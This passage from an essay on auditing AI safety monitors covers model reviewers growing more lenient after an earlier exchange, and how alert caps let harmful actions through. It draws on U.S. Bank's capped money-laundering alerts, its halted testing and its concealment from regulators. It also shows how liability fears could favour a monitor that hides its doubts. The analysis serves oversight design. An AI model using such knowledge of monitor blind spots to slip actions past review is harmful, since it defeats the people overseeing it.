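This leniency mostly helped in their tests. The share of wrong solutions the models caught was only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points lower than in a session with no earlier exchange. The researchers also checked 50 of one model's original false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be simply mistaken. They found no clear improvement in the models' ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the models had mainly raised their threshold for flagging an error. Two other models, which the researchers had excluded because they barely responded to changes in framing, did not become more lenient.

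A similar shift could help or harm an audit of dismissals. Suppose one dismissal in 7,800 is harmful and each false alarm costs $3 to check. If the auditor's false alarm rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, as one model's did, the company would save about $820 for each harmful dismissal. But if detection also fell by 1.6 points, as it did for that model, the company would lose money overall whenever a missed item cost more than about $51,000. The company should make this trade-off deliberately, by starting each check in a fresh session and regularly testing the auditor on the same known cases.

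### What U.S. Bank found below its threshold

U.S. Bank ran a useful test of what its monitor was leaving out, then stopped it because the results were bad. The main account is the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company agreed was accurate. US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect the money comes from crime. From April 2004, U.S. Bank looked for such transactions with software called SearchSpace. One part, Security Blanket, scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, and another applied 22 rules called Queries.

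The bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, on its vendor's advice. As the bank grew, it cut the number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. Staff acknowledged in writing as early as 2005 that these limits increasingly depended on staffing, and for much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, the software flagged wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

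From at least 2007, the bank also had investigators review samples of alerts just below the limits on several Queries. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47 alerts, and 17 led to a suspicious activity report. (The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In December the officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could use the results to argue for more reviews. The officer got no reply and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

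In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests said that 30% to 80% of the alerts sampled over the past year had led to reports, depending on the query. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, puts the average at 50%. Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to review more alerts but didn't have enough investigators, and in April 2012 the bank ended the tests instead.

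The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold, but the analysis behind this used a small sample in which fewer than half had done so. According to the Statement of Facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to address. The employee who prepared the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

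In 2014, questions from the OCC led the bank to bring in outside lawyers, and a consultant sampled the uninvestigated accounts again. The OCC later required a review of old transactions. The Treasury's *Complaint* (2018) gives the results of both the sampling and the review.

| Review | Items reviewed | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's tests to October 2009 | 47 alerts | 17 (36%) |
| Bank's tests in the year to November 2011 | Alerts from four Queries | 30% to 80% |
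| Consultant, below the Query limits | 68 accounts | 26 (38%) |
| Consultant, below the Security Blanket limit | 97 accounts | 21 (22%) |
| Review of old transactions | 24,179 alerts | 2,121 reports (9%) |

The results are not fully comparable because the consultant counted accounts whose activity had no reasonable explanation, while the other rows count reports to the government. A report shows only that the bank had grounds for suspicion, not that a crime took place. The lower rate in the last row is consistent with the earlier warning about focused samples. The bank's own tests covered alerts just below the limits, so they couldn't measure everything it had missed, but they did show that at least three in ten of those alerts were worth reviewing.

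That is why a cap was much harder to defend at U.S. Bank than it would be for the items auto mode flags and then clears, which are probably harmful far less often. The weekly quota of dismissed items proposed earlier is also a cap based on staff time. A company can justify the quota only if it keeps measuring what the quota leaves out and raises the quota when the results are bad.

U.S. Bank also shows that an organization can disclose figures without revealing the problem behind them. It gave the OCC some of its monthly alert targets and test results in 2008 and 2010, but it didn't reveal that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. In 2013, the executive overseeing the program removed references to the caps from a presentation that new compliance officers had drafted for the chief executive. An auditor therefore needs the original records as well as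 the summary that managers approve.

After a new officer ordered the bank to stop limiting Security Blanket alerts, staff replaced the monthly cap in February 2013 with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total stayed between 380 and 610, so the change made little difference. It would have been accurate to record that the cap had been removed, but a new test of activity scoring below the thresholds would have shown that the problem remained.

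The bank had nobody independent to run such a test. The OCC recommended an independent review of SearchSpace in 2008 and again in 2010. In 2013, the employee who managed the software was still writing the review himself and asking a colleague to sign it. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost "tens of thousands" of dollars.

Comparing the software's records with the branches' would have revealed another gap. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union money transfers, about half of them for people who weren't its customers. SearchSpace never examined those transfers, so no test of its alerts could have found the suspicious ones.

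In February 2018, U.S. Bancorp (2018), the parent company, announced that it would pay $613 million. iNFOnews' *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges* breaks this down into $453 million to the Treasury through the federal prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. The prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, reports that they also filed two criminal charges but agreed to defer them for two years. One charge concerned a customer who had laundered the proceeds of illegal payday loans through the bank, so the total covers much more than the decision to stop testing.

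### Reasons not to look

Once U.S. Bank knew what lay below its threshold, it had to hire more people, accept a known failure or stop collecting the evidence. The Treasury later used the test results to argue that the bank had knowingly broken the law. Investigators would have had a weaker case against a bank that had never run the tests, so other organizations could conclude that it is safer not to test.

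Bank law limits that advantage. In a civil case, FinCEN doesn't have to prove that a bank knew it was breaking the law; reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough. The Statement of Facts adds that banks should test their alert thresholds, document why they suit the bank's risks, and have the system independently validated. US cervical screening laboratories have a more specific duty to reread at least a tenth of the cases they call negative. Under rules like these, an organization that stops looking is in violation even if nobody can show what it would have found. A company without such a duty can skip the audit and avoid both its cost and any awkward evidence.

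Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%. These figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by the AI company AZmed. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

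Unfortunately, this could lead a company to prefer a monitor that doesn't report doubts. If the monitor calls an action benign without reporting any doubt, a reviewer who agrees may get some of the protection that the radiologist got when the AI made the same mistake. If the monitor flags the action as doubtful and the reviewer still clears it, the log will contain a warning that the reviewer ignored.

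But the same research suggests that telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can reduce liability. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also reports that giving jurors the AI's error rates reduced perceived liability. A company that had recorded that only one item in 7,800 in a pile was harmful could explain why a careful reviewer might clear an item that later proved harmful. However, the participants read short written cases about medicine, so a real jury could treat an AI agent's mistake differently.

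Error rates would not have helped U.S. Bank, because its records showed that the warnings were often right. The case shows that a company is safer keeping such records if it also acts on them. The law can also put pressure on individual managers. In March 2020, FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations, after subordinates had warned him about the caps. It was the agency's first such penalty on a bank compliance officer, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

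Personal penalties give managers a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to discourage people from writing them down. In December 2012, the bank's new anti-money-laundering officer emailed a senior executive about his concerns over the Western Union transfers. The Treasury's complaint alleges that the executive dismissed the concerns and reprimanded the officer for putting them in an email. An audit that sends its raw results directly to a board or regulator is harder to suppress than one that depends on an employee being willing to write such an email.

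A company can also decide what it will do about bad results before it sees them. U.S. Bank could have agreed to keep lowering each limit until fewer than one in ten of the alerts just below it led to a report. After the 2009 result, it would have had to review more alerts and find the staff to do so. A company with an AI monitor could agree on a maximum number of confirmed harmful actions in a sample. If reviewers confirmed more than that, the monitor would have to ask the user before allowing that kind of action until a new sample came back below the maximum.

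Regulators could make it less risky for companies to look for errors by reducing penalties for those they find and report themselves. Removing penalties entirely would let a company keep a failing monitor running for years as long as it kept measuring the failures. The reduction could instead apply only if the company fixes each problem by a deadline and passes a new independent test. U.S. Bank would have qualified for the reduction by finding the problem in 2009, but would have lost it well before it stopped testing in 2012.
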